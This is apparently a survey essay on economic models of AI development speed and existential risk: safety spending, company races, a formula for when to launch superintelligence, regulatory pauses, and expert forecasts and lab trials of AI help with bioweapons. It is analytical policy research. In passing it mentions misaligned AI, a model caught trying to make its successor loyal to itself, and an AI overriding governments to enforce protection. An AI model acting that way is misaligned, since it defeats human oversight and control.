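Two recent models of AI development assume that faster AI progress does not itself speed up safety progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the level of AI capability that society can safely handle rises at a fixed rate, however fast companies advance. In Gan's main scenario, a given share of computing power devoted to safety research produces the same amount of knowledge each month, however capable AI models have become. This is why slower development can lower the risk in Gan's model.

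AI might instead speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. Gan cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. But nobody has measured how much that research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Treaties, legislation and trust between governments may also benefit from AI more slowly than laboratory work does.

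### When society spends too little on safety

Actual policy may be far from what the planner would choose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this greatly understates the true effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and many measures that people take mainly to prevent smaller disasters. Still, Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of output on AI risk alone is justified in most of the scenarios he considers. One percent of world output would be thousands of times Ord's figure.

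Underspending on safety increases the danger, but does not by itself make faster progress harmful. Suppose that, in the simulation, whoever sets safety policy counts only a tenth of the value of the future. This could happen if ten equal countries each bore the full cost of their own safety measures but ignored the benefit to the other nine. Safety spending would not begin until around 2130, when the hazard would have reached about 0.9 percent a year. Humanity's chance of lasting survival would fall from 65 percent to roughly 10 percent. A ten-year leap in technology would still increase that chance slightly, because wealth would still eventually lead to more safety.

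If society never spends anything on safety, the hazard instead rises by 2 percent a year without limit, and a catastrophe is more likely than not within about 135 years. Faster growth would shorten that period, whereas halting technology today would extend it to about 690 years. Spending a fixed share of potential consumption on safety would only postpone the catastrophe, because the hazard would start lower but keep growing at the same rate.

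A safety policy that is adequate at one speed of technological growth can also fail at a faster one. Suppose governments keep to the planner's original schedule for x even when technology speeds up. In the long run, x falls by 1.2 percent a year on that schedule, which by itself would lower the hazard by 2.4 percent a year, enough to offset technology growth of 2 percent a year. If growth rises permanently to 2.4 percent, the hazard stops falling and catastrophe becomes certain.

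Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of becoming wealthy sooner. In the last example, however, policy is optimal until growth changes, and a modest acceleration is enough to make it fail. The effect of speed therefore depends on whether safety rules keep up with technology, as well as on how strict they are today.

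In the model behind the Kuznets curve, growth improves safety largely by leading society to accept severe limits on dangerous technology sooner. This benefit depends on governments actually imposing those limits, so the curve is not an argument for deregulation.

### Objections and replies

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, but criticises an earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model for tying existential risk to consumption. Harris explains that Thorstad thinks the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself, and that richer people might do little to limit those risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model avoids this problem because its hazard depends directly on technology.

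This answers only part of the objection, because the current model still assumes that society can always reduce the hazard by consuming less of what technology makes possible. That seems reasonable for a dangerous product that governments can ban, but less so for a published recipe for a deadly virus, which remains available however much consumption society gives up. If such dangers grow faster than society can contain them, β is not greater than α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that survival would then be impossible at any speed, so this possibility gives no long-term reason to slow down. However, it makes their optimism about survival harder to justify.

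Readers raised other objections in 2019, when Aschenbrenner posted a first draft titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. One noted that the curves covered hundreds of years, whereas many people expect AI to cause either extinction or a lasting transformation within decades. A period of faster growth might then increase the danger before its benefits appeared. Another reader replied that a higher growth rate would compress the whole curve into fewer years, but accepted that the benefits might never arrive if AI came first.

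The same reader expected the hazard to fall sharply if growth stopped, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 19 percent over the next century from human causes, and the reader thought stopping growth might cut this to between 0.3 and 4 percent. Someone pointed out in reply that much of Ord's figure comes from technologies that do not exist yet. If today's hazard were 1 percent a century, mostly from existing dangers such as nuclear arsenals, stopping growth might reduce it only to 0.8 percent. These claims are compatible, because stopping growth might do little to reduce the hazard now but still prevent a large increase later.

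A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that the case for acceleration probably fails if the peak of the risk curve is very high, as it might be with advanced AI. Under pure state risk, however, a high peak is a stronger reason to pass it quickly. The commenter also proposes lowering the peak by devoting a larger share of resources to safety without slowing growth. This could do much more good than a change of speed, since a ten-year leap in the simulation removes only about 0.011 of a cumulative risk of 0.43.

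Another criticism of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* is that it assumes a single planner. In the paper's forum discussion, Carl Shulman objected that fear of rivals drives much of the danger, however rich people are. A wealthy country may value its citizens' lives highly and still build weapons because its enemies are building them. *The Economics of p(doom)* also notes that poor coordination could prevent the hazard from ever starting to fall. It adds that society might underestimate the risk and fail to act if a powerful AI's values become fixed before people recognise the danger.

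Aschenbrenner agreed that extra safety spending might currently do more good than extra growth. But he argued that some safety spending helps only temporarily, while even one year of slightly faster growth makes people permanently richer and therefore willing to spend more on safety. His argument holds only if they can act on that willingness.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives some support for the link between wealth and safety. It concludes that standard economic models predict that safety will take increasing priority over growth, and that these models seem consistent with the data. This makes it more plausible that rich countries want safety, but it does not address Shulman's point about what rivals do to each other.

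### Speeding up protection instead of everything

If technologies can advance at different speeds, society has more options than speeding up or slowing down all of them together. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development, which says that people should delay dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and hasten those that protect against dangers from nature or from other technologies. Even if nobody can permanently prevent an invention, it may do less harm if a defence arrives first.

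Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer pathogens may reduce the existential risk from pandemics more than changing the speed of all research.

The example below uses invented growth rates to show why relative speed matters. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and stays proportional to the ratio of dangerous to protective capability.

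| Effect of AI | Growth of dangerous capability (% a year) | Growth of protective capability (% a year) | Chance of lasting survival (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 90 |
| Doubles both rates | 4 | 6 | 95 |
| Doubles the first, raises the second by half | 4 | 4.5 | 82 |
| Doubles the first only | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Doubles the second only | 2 | 6 | 98 |

Doubling both rates helps here because protection was already growing faster than danger. If danger had been growing by 3 percent and protection by 2, catastrophe would have been certain either way, and doubling both rates would have brought it sooner.

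AI developers can apply the principle by giving more computing power to safety research, including research done by AI systems. Gan compares several rules for this. One, a "safety floor", takes computing power only from customers, so if safety research turns out to be useless, it wastes resources but adds no danger. In that case, a rule that also cuts computing power for development would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

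Slowing development helps if safety research works well. Gan tests the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research and the hazard. Rules that set minimum shares for customers and safety research, leaving less for development, lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. Rules that mainly delay the later stages of development are less reliable. For example, making developers use older models for their own research could raise the chance by as much as 12 points or lower it by as much as 36.

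Putting safety first also deprives customers of some of the value of AI services. Under the policy that reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, developers spend a year on safety research alone and then follow their original development path. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

One objection to using AI for defence is that protective and dangerous uses often depend on the same models. A system that finds weaknesses in software can help a company repair them or help a criminal exploit them. A system that can automate safety research can probably also help build a more capable successor. Making AI better at defence may therefore also bring the dangers sooner.

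Differential development is still possible when different uses share the same models, because developers can choose who gets access first and how much computing power each use receives. But they can also reverse these choices. Gan notes that Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between uses. Outsiders would find it hard to check how the company used that pool, because safety research can look much like capabilities research. Some safety research may also speed up capabilities directly. Gan includes this effect in one of the ten sets of assumptions, and shifting computing power to safety early still lowers the risk under those assumptions.

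### When rivals replace the single planner

Several companies and countries are developing AI, and each may decide differently from a planner who considers the whole danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize. A catastrophe caused by any one of them would destroy what all three have at stake.

Each company counts only its own third of the loss, and moving faster improves its chance of winning, so it will accept another month of delay only if that month reduces cumulative risk by at least 0.083. If the companies decided together, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. If they race, they pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to development, they take 69 months, and the chance is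 6 percent. If the rule can delay them by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

Gan again starts from the AI Futures Project's judgments and adjusts the strength of the competition until the companies choose the 18-month pace, so these figures do not show that a real race would be this dangerous. If safety research produced nothing, the racing companies would not choose to slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

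Competition can also undo part of a safety policy. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies respond by raising the share they devote to development from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent if the companies also coordinated their speed. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on the race. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

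Greater wealth may not make competitors more careful, even though a more valuable future leads the planner in the Kuznets model to spend more on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. It also finds that dividing the same total resources among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed.

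Models differ on whether a greater danger would restrain the race. In Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, it does not, because a catastrophe would hurt a company equally whether the company or its rival caused it. The size of the loss therefore cancels out when the company decides whether to move first. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which companies release AI despite a negative expected value. Making developers liable for the harm, or making the winner share the prize, could prevent such releases.

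Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite result. In their model of two companies, both race if the danger is low, but restraint is the only equilibrium if the danger is high enough. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible.

The difference comes largely from what happens when one company holds back. Tan assumes the race is already under way and the winner takes nearly everything, so a company that waits expects its rival to go ahead and expose both to the same danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies watch each other and can change speed at any time. A leader that pauses reduces the danger to itself, and its rival also has a reason to stop before the danger becomes too great. This restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their most capable models, because one could then build a larger lead before the other could respond.

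## When to take a dangerous step that would lower other risks

Suppose a single careful decision-maker with no rivals could choose when to launch the first superintelligent AI. The launch is a transition risk, and researchers may be able to make it safer with more time. But if the AI would also protect humanity from pandemics and nuclear war, waiting leaves people exposed to those dangers for longer.

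### A rule for the launch date

Damon Binder proposed a minimal model of this choice in 2021. In it, humanity faces a constant background hazard b until it launches the AI at date T. With probability p(T), the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and everyone dies. Otherwise humanity is safe for good. The only aim is to maximise the chance of reaching safety. Bostrom mentions this model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), but asks instead how long to wait for the sake of people now alive.

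A slightly more general version lets the AI remove only a share f of the background hazard and add a lasting hazard a of its own. The chance of surviving until a distant date H is then

e^(−bT) × (1 − p(T)) × e^(−((1−f)b + a)(H − T)).

The factors are the chances of surviving the wait, the launch and the time afterwards. Their product is highest when

−p′/(1 − p) = f·b − a,

where −p′ is the amount by which the launch risk falls each year. The left side is the proportional gain in the chance of surviving the launch from another year of work. The right side is the net hazard that the AI would remove during that year. As long as the left side is larger, humanity should wait. The date H doesn't appear, so people who care about the next two centuries and people who care about the next million years should choose the same launch date, provided they agree that there should be a launch.

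Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent today and halves every ten years, and a successful AI removes all other risk (f = 1, a = 0). The table shows the chance of reaching safety.

| Years of delay | Launch risk (%) | Chance of reaching safety if b is 0.1% a year (%) | Chance if b is 1% a year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 7 | 12.3 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 93.1 | 77.8 |
| 38 | 1.4 | 94.9 | 67.4 |
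| 60 | 0.3 | 93.9 | 54.7 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 90.5 | 36.8 |

The best delay is about 38 years if the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and about 7 years if it is 1 percent. Someone who thought the two values equally likely, and did not expect to learn which was right, should wait about 15 years. Reducing the other risks by ordinary means helps more than any choice of date. If the background hazard falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent a year, the best achievable chance of survival rises from 82 to 95 percent, because waiting becomes safer.

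The less an AI would reduce other risks, the longer the best delay before launching it would be. If it cut them from 0.1 to 0.04 percent a year, the best delay would be 45 years. If it halved the 0.1 percent risk but added a lasting risk of 0.05 percent a year, it would offer no net protection, and any launch risk would be a reason not to build it.

The speed of safety research has a less obvious effect.

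| Time for launch risk to halve | Best delay if b is 0.1% a year | Best delay if b is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 24 years | 8 years |
| 10 years | 38 years | 7 years |
| 50 years | 79 years | None |
| 100 years | 67 years | None |
| 200 years | None | None |

The longest delays occur when research moves at an intermediate speed. If research is fast, the launch risk soon becomes small enough to accept. If it is very slow, waiting reduces that risk too little to justify longer exposure to the other risks. "None" means that launching immediately is better than launching later, not that a 20 percent risk is small.

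The rule can mislead if progress is uneven, because it compares each date only with dates close to it. Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent today, and researchers make no progress for ten years and then halve it overnight. With no progress this year, the rule favours launching now, which gives an 80 percent chance of safety. Waiting for the breakthrough gives 89 percent if b is 0.1 percent. However fast the research, a long enough wait is worse than launching now, even if the launch risk falls to zero. With a 20 percent launch risk today, that point comes after about 223 years if b is 0.1 percent, or 22 years if b is 1 percent.

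A government that cares mainly about its own survival faces a higher b than humanity does, since many wars would destroy the government but leave humanity alive. If its b is 1 percent and humanity's is 0.1 percent, it will launch after 7 years instead of 38, and humanity's chance of reaching safety will be 87 percent instead of 95. Sharing safety techniques with such a government can improve humanity's chance even though the government would launch sooner. If a new technique halved the launch risk today, the government would launch at once with a 10 percent risk, and humanity's chance would rise from 87 to 90 percent. Sharing does harm only if the government then launches before a more careful developer would have.

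### Whether to build it at all

The timing rule assumes that humanity will build the AI at some point. Whether building it now is better than never building it is a separate question, and here the horizon matters. Over H years, building now gives a better chance of survival if

p < 1 − e^(−(f·b − a)H).

| Net hazard removed, f·b − a (% a year) | Highest acceptable p over 50 years (%) | Over 100 years (%) | Over 1,000 years (%) |
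|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 9.5 | 63 |
| 1 | 39 | 63 | 99.995 |

The fact that launching is safer than never launching is a poor reason to launch now, because waiting can be safer still. Over a long enough horizon, almost any launch risk is lower than the risk of never launching, since a constant hazard will eventually destroy humanity anyway. In the example with b at 0.1 percent, launching immediately at 20 percent risk is much safer than never launching over a thousand years, but waiting 38 years cuts the total risk from 20 percent to about 5 percent.

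Over a single century, humanity's chance of survival is 94.9 percent if it launches the AI in 38 years, 90.5 percent if it never does, and 80 percent if it launches now. Comparing only the last two options would lead to the opposite mistake of concluding that humanity should never build the AI. AI may be too dangerous to build today but safe enough to build later, and humanity may eventually need it without needing it soon.

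### How much safety a year of waiting buys

McAleese estimated in 2022 that a superintelligent AI launched that year would have about a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would reduce this by about one percentage point. Waiting would also expose humanity to state risks such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, but based on Ord's figures these came to only about 0.003 percent a year. The yearly reduction in AI risk would therefore be about 300 times the yearly risk from waiting. McAleese concludes that if state risks were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

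Dangers from other future technologies, such as engineered pathogens, are much larger. McAleese combines Ord's estimates into a total of about 8 percent this century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. McAleese therefore suggests that speeding up AI might lower total risk if the other risks are larger than AI's, and that slowing it down would lower total risk if they are smaller.

The timing rule depends on how fast each risk changes with delay, so comparing the totals is the wrong test. Spread evenly over a century, an 8 percent risk from other hazards is 0.083 percent a year, about a twelfth of the yearly reduction in AI risk that McAleese expects from safety research. With these numbers, humanity should wait the full fifty years until the AI risk reaches zero, even though it would face about a 4 percent risk from other hazards in the meantime. Launching immediately would be best only if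 the other hazards exceeded 2 percent a year, or 86 percent over a century.

Lower estimates of AI risk make the choice much closer. If the launch risk were 10 percent and fell by only 0.1 percentage points a year, waiting a century to remove it would raise the chance of survival from 90 to 92 percent.

The steady one-point fall is a guess. Going from 2 percent to 1 is probably much harder than going from 50 to 49. McAleese also expects diminishing returns, but thinks that a growing number of researchers will offset them, along with experiments that become more relevant as existing models come to resemble the first superintelligence. If the risk instead falls by 2 percent of its current level each year, it still drops by one point in the first year but more slowly after that. With the other hazards at 0.083 percent a year, the best delay is then 126 years, after which the launch risk is still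 4 percent. The chance of reaching safety is 86 percent, compared with 96 percent if progress is steady.

By the same argument about relevance, time alone may not make AI safer. If a delay stops the development of stronger models, researchers spend the extra years studying weak ones, and what they learn may not apply to superintelligence. The launch risk could even rise if hardware keeps improving during the delay. McAleese calls this a hardware overhang, in which chips become so cheap and powerful that many small groups, including some with no safety staff, can afford to build a superintelligence, and competition between them gets worse. *Superintelligence 27* reports Bostrom's further worry that developers with more computing power need less understanding of what they are building.

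Slowing hardware progress would avoid this problem, but McAleese doubts that governments could easily do it, since chip makers have strong reasons to keep improving their products. During a long delay, a war between great powers might end cooperation on safety. Genetic engineering might also produce more capable researchers, who would work on both AI and its safety. McAleese thinks safety would gain more, because developers can build AI by trial and error but may have to get its safety right the first time.

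### Which dangerous technology should come first

The constant b in the timing rule leaves out dangers that arrive with a particular invention, such as advanced nanotechnology, which would build machines molecule by molecule. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argues that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks in any case. A superintelligence that came first and went well could protect people from the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism, whereas if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive it without that help and then survive superintelligence as well. McAleese, who traces the argument to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, calls the strategy of building superintelligence first "reordering."

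The strategy's weakness is that bringing AI forward leaves less time to make it safe. Suppose the other technology carries a one-off risk of 8 percent, and AI carries a 20 percent risk if it comes first. Launching AI first gives an 80 percent chance of surviving both. Launching it second is better if its risk is then below 13 percent, because the chance of surviving both is 0.92 times the chance of surviving the later AI launch.

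The other technology's arrival date also matters. Suppose that in the earlier example, where b is 0.1 percent and the AI risk halves every ten years, the 8 percent danger will occur on a known date. Humanity can launch AI just before that date, or face the danger without it and launch AI after 38 years.

| Arrival of the other technology | Chance of reaching safety if AI comes just before it (%) | Chance if AI waits until year 38 (%) |
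|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 85.4 | 87.3 |
| In 10 years | 89.1 | 87.3 |
| In 20 years | 93.1 | 87.3 |

The two choices are about equal if the other technology arrives in seven years. If it arrives sooner, AI would still be so dangerous that humanity does better to face the other technology first. An imminent danger can therefore be a weaker reason to hurry AI than a more distant one.

Humanity might also change the order by delaying the other technology instead of hurrying AI. If governments could hold it back until year 38, the chance of reaching safety would return to 94.9 percent. McAleese favours this form of differential technology development but expects it to require a great deal of international cooperation. Bostrom prefers to have superintelligence before nanotechnology, but this doesn't commit him to wanting AI sooner, and he considers faster hardware undesirable.

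If many dangerous inventions arrive one after another, the background hazard b may rise over time, as Bostrom expects. The timing rule still works if we use the value of b at the moment of launch. If b starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every ten years, the best delay in the example falls from 38 years to 19. Successful work on vaccines or arms control would lower b and lengthen the best delay.

### Whether AI would remove the other risks

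The case for an early launch depends on f, the share of background risk that AI would remove. McAleese sets f close to 1 by defining an aligned superintelligence as one that is not itself a danger and is capable enough to eliminate every other danger. But a definition can't show that a defence exists against every threat, or that people would let the AI use it. To stop anyone anywhere from making a deadly virus, an AI might need to monitor every laboratory and override governments that objected. Rival states might go to war to prevent this. A system with that much power could also keep one regime in charge forever, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Some of the protection in f may therefore come with a higher a or p.

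AI might also make other dangers arrive sooner. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI that could replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. It argues that this would create many different challenges, and that some of the preparation for them has to happen before AI can help.

Suppose these inventions carry a combined one-off risk of 8 percent soon after the launch, whatever its date. The best launch date doesn't change, because humanity faces the same extra danger whether it launches now or later. But the highest acceptable launch risk, compared with never building AI, falls from 9.5 percent to 1.6 percent if the net hazard is 0.1 percent a year over a century. If humanity would have made the same inventions within that century anyway, with the same danger, the 8 percent risk applies with or without AI, and the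 limit returns to 9.5 percent.

### When the AI already in use is the danger of waiting

The dangers of waiting discussed so far come from pandemics, wars and other technologies. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* studies a later stage, when the danger comes from AI systems already in use. Gan's model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Throughout, developers face the risk of continuing to use the current AI system (state hazard) and the risk of moving to a stronger one (step hazard), and safety research reduces both.

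Suppose developers pause for a month and afterwards continue along the same path. Gan shows that each month of a short pause lowers cumulative risk by about

m·A − w,

where m is the rate at which research reduces later hazards, A is the cumulative risk still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use. This is the timing rule in other symbols. The chance of surviving what lies ahead is e^(−A), so m·A is the proportional gain from another month of work, and w takes the place of the background hazard.

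At the start of the main scenario, A is 1.386 and m is 0.086 a month, so a month of research removes 0.119 of cumulative risk. Keeping the first model in use for that month adds only 0.002. Late in development, the model in use is more dangerous and new knowledge has less future risk to reduce, so from month 15.9 a pause raises the total. If developers move computing power from development to safety research during the pause, it can still lower the total until month 16.7. If they use all their computing power to serve customers, a pause stops lowering the total at month 14.8.

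Gan's policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent by having developers spend a year on safety research before following the original development path. It takes advantage of growth in computing power, which doubles every six months. After the year, developers have four times as much computing power, so they need only an eighth of it, instead of half, to develop at the original pace. They use the other seven eighths for more safety research until development is complete.

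The 8 percent figure assumes that safety research is only 69 percent as productive as in the main scenario, while the 75 percent figure assumes the main scenario. At the main scenario's productivity, the 8 percent would fall to 2 percent. If developers kept safety research at its usual 5 percent share after the first year and gave the spare computing power to customers, the risk would be 9 percent.

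The inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating American AI companies. It gives the 18 months and the 75 percent only "for the sake of example", and says it is highly uncertain how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to align. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, and Gan uses that estimate as the longest permissible delay.

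Gan then asks what a regulator could promise without knowing how well safety research works. The regulator wants to keep the total hazard from three companies below about 5 percent a month and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times that limit, so research would have to halve it almost six times. In the main scenario, each halving takes at least 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the research would take at least 17 months. Development plus the permitted delay lasts 30 months, so no regulator could keep both promises if research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed. With the policy of learning first, the regulator can keep both as long as research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed.

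Ordinary background risk hardly matters over such a short period. Even at 1 percent a year, a one-year delay would add about one percentage point of background risk, but it could lower the risk from AI by more than 60 points. The result depends far more on whether safety research works and whether a rival overtakes the developers who wait.

Because computing power keeps growing, a year's pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research produced nothing. Developers would return with more computing power and spend less time with the most dangerous models. (The previous example, in which a useless pause raised the risk from 75 to 76 percent, assumed that computing power stood still.) A useless pause after month 12.8 would raise the risk. This calculation assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed (ζ = 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's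 model). If ζ is higher, rushing to catch up after a pause could be more dangerous than never pausing. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that unused computing power could lead to very fast progress if an international agreement collapsed.

### Pausing early or late

The AI Futures Project thinks that time late in development is worth more than time early on, because rushing is more dangerous then and more capable AI systems can help with safety research and government. In Gan's main scenario, it is best to pause at the start, but Gan assumes there that safety research is equally productive throughout and that early lessons apply fully to later models. The table shows how a 12-month pause performs when these assumptions change. In each case, the risk without a pause is 75 percent.

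| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that still applies at the end (%) | Best month to begin the pause | Fall in risk if it begins at once (points) | Fall in risk if it begins in the best month (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100 | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times | 100 | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same | 50 | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times | 50 | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

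Waiting before pausing helps noticeably only if later research is much more productive and early knowledge also loses much of its value, and even then the gain is only about three points. Pausing too late can do harm, so with these numbers an early pause is safer for someone unsure which row is right. But the threefold increase is also an assumption. If AI systems near the end of development could do decades of human safety research in a few months, the case for waiting would be much stronger.

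The danger of a late pause also depends on whether the current model stays in use. The AI Futures Project suggests that a company which catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model itself should withdraw it and wait for better safeguards. If withdrawal removed the state hazard completely, w would be zero, and a pause would lower the risk at any stage, as long as research still made some progress. But the company would have to do that research without its best model, and any older model it used instead would carry some hazard.

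### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Delay can be useful even if it makes AI no safer, because people may find out how dangerous it is before they launch it. Suppose the 20 percent launch risk means there is a one-in-five chance that a particular AI design is certain to kill everyone. If ten years of study would show whether the design is fatal, people could wait for the result and launch it only if it is safe. With b at 0.1 percent a year, humanity's chance of surviving the century would then be 97 percent, compared with 80 percent if people launched the design now and 90.5 percent if they never launched it.

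Ten years of study might also show nothing, if the fault appears only when people use the AI on a large scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo model both possibilities in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company gradually scales up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and it learns both from time spent at a given scale and from expanding. Waiting postpones any benefits, but expanding is risky because the company cannot later reduce the scale. The two kinds of learning can also depend on each other, as when a side effect becomes visible only after many people have used a product for several years.

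The company may want to expand too quickly because it may gain more than society if the technology succeeds, or suffer less if it fails. It may also know things that the regulator does not. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result. At each date the regulator caps the scale of the technology, raises the cap when the evidence allows, and charges the company nothing for staying below it. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control, using only its own information.

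The limit works because a company that stands to gain more from success and lose less from failure than society does would normally expand up to the limit. If it expands more slowly, that is because it expects to learn something that may make it want to stop, and this caution benefits society too. A tax on expansion could discourage the company even when it had good evidence that the technology was safe. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would still want to follow at every later date.

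This is a reason to prefer a limit that responds to evidence over a pause of fixed length. Developers could proceed before the year was over if tests went well, and the pause could be extended to five years if they went badly. But the model doesn't determine how high the cap should be, which depends on the regulator's estimates of the danger and of how much each further step would reveal. Learning by doing is also of limited use against extinction. A failed trial can provide a warning only if people survive to act on it, and a small trial may not reveal a fault that appears only when an AI is powerful enough to take control.

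## Evidence on AI and the risks of pandemics, nuclear war and natural disasters

The case for launching AI early depends on how much AI would reduce the risk from other causes. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers have tested whether AI models help beginners in a laboratory and whether the models recommend nuclear strikes in simulated crises. Forecasters have estimated how AI might change the rate of large epidemics.

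To estimate existential risk from such findings, we need to know how often a kind of disaster happens and how likely each one is to end humanity. The hazard rate is the product of the two. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1 percent a year, and one such war in a hundred would cause extinction, the hazard rate is 0.01 percent a year. An AI that prevented half of all nuclear wars would halve this rate, provided it prevented the worst wars as often as the others, but one that prevented only the smallest wars might save millions of lives and hardly change the rate.

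Most disasters are very unlikely to end humanity. The 2025 article *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time.

### What experts expect from AI and engineered pandemics

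The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting world events). They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The table shows the median expert's answers under different assumptions about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

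| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in a year (%) |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4 |

A yearly risk of 0.3 percent amounts to about 3 percent over ten years, and one of 1.5 percent amounts to about 14 percent. The safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the increase. Under them, AI companies would stop users from getting around a model's restrictions, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts also assumed that companies keep their best models private, because anyone with a copy of a model can try to remove its restrictions.

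Most of the experts expected AI to reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040. But the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that in April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could already match the top virologists. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

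If the experts' conditional estimate were right, the risk should now be about 1.5 percent a year. Yet forecasters did not raise their estimates that far after o3 passed the test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, whose median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the second panel had different members and its question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Still, it suggests that people react less to a high test score than they expect to beforehand.

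Neither survey asked about extinction. A toll of 100,000 is about one in 80,000 people alive today, and COVID-19 killed many times that number without threatening humanity's survival. If one in a thousand such epidemics would cause extinction, a rise in the yearly risk from 0.3 to 1.5 percent would add about 0.12 percentage points to existential risk over a century. If only one in 100,000 would, the increase would be about 0.001 points. Nobody knows the true fraction, and AI could raise it by helping a skilled group make a pathogen far deadlier than any natural disease.

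### Whether AI models help novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured what beginners can do with a model's advice, which test scores don't show. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work on tasks that together resembled producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety filters turned off.

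Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through most of the intermediate steps. The trial makes a very large effect from the models of that time unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

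Models help much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also did better than experts on three of the four sets of tasks that experts also attempted.

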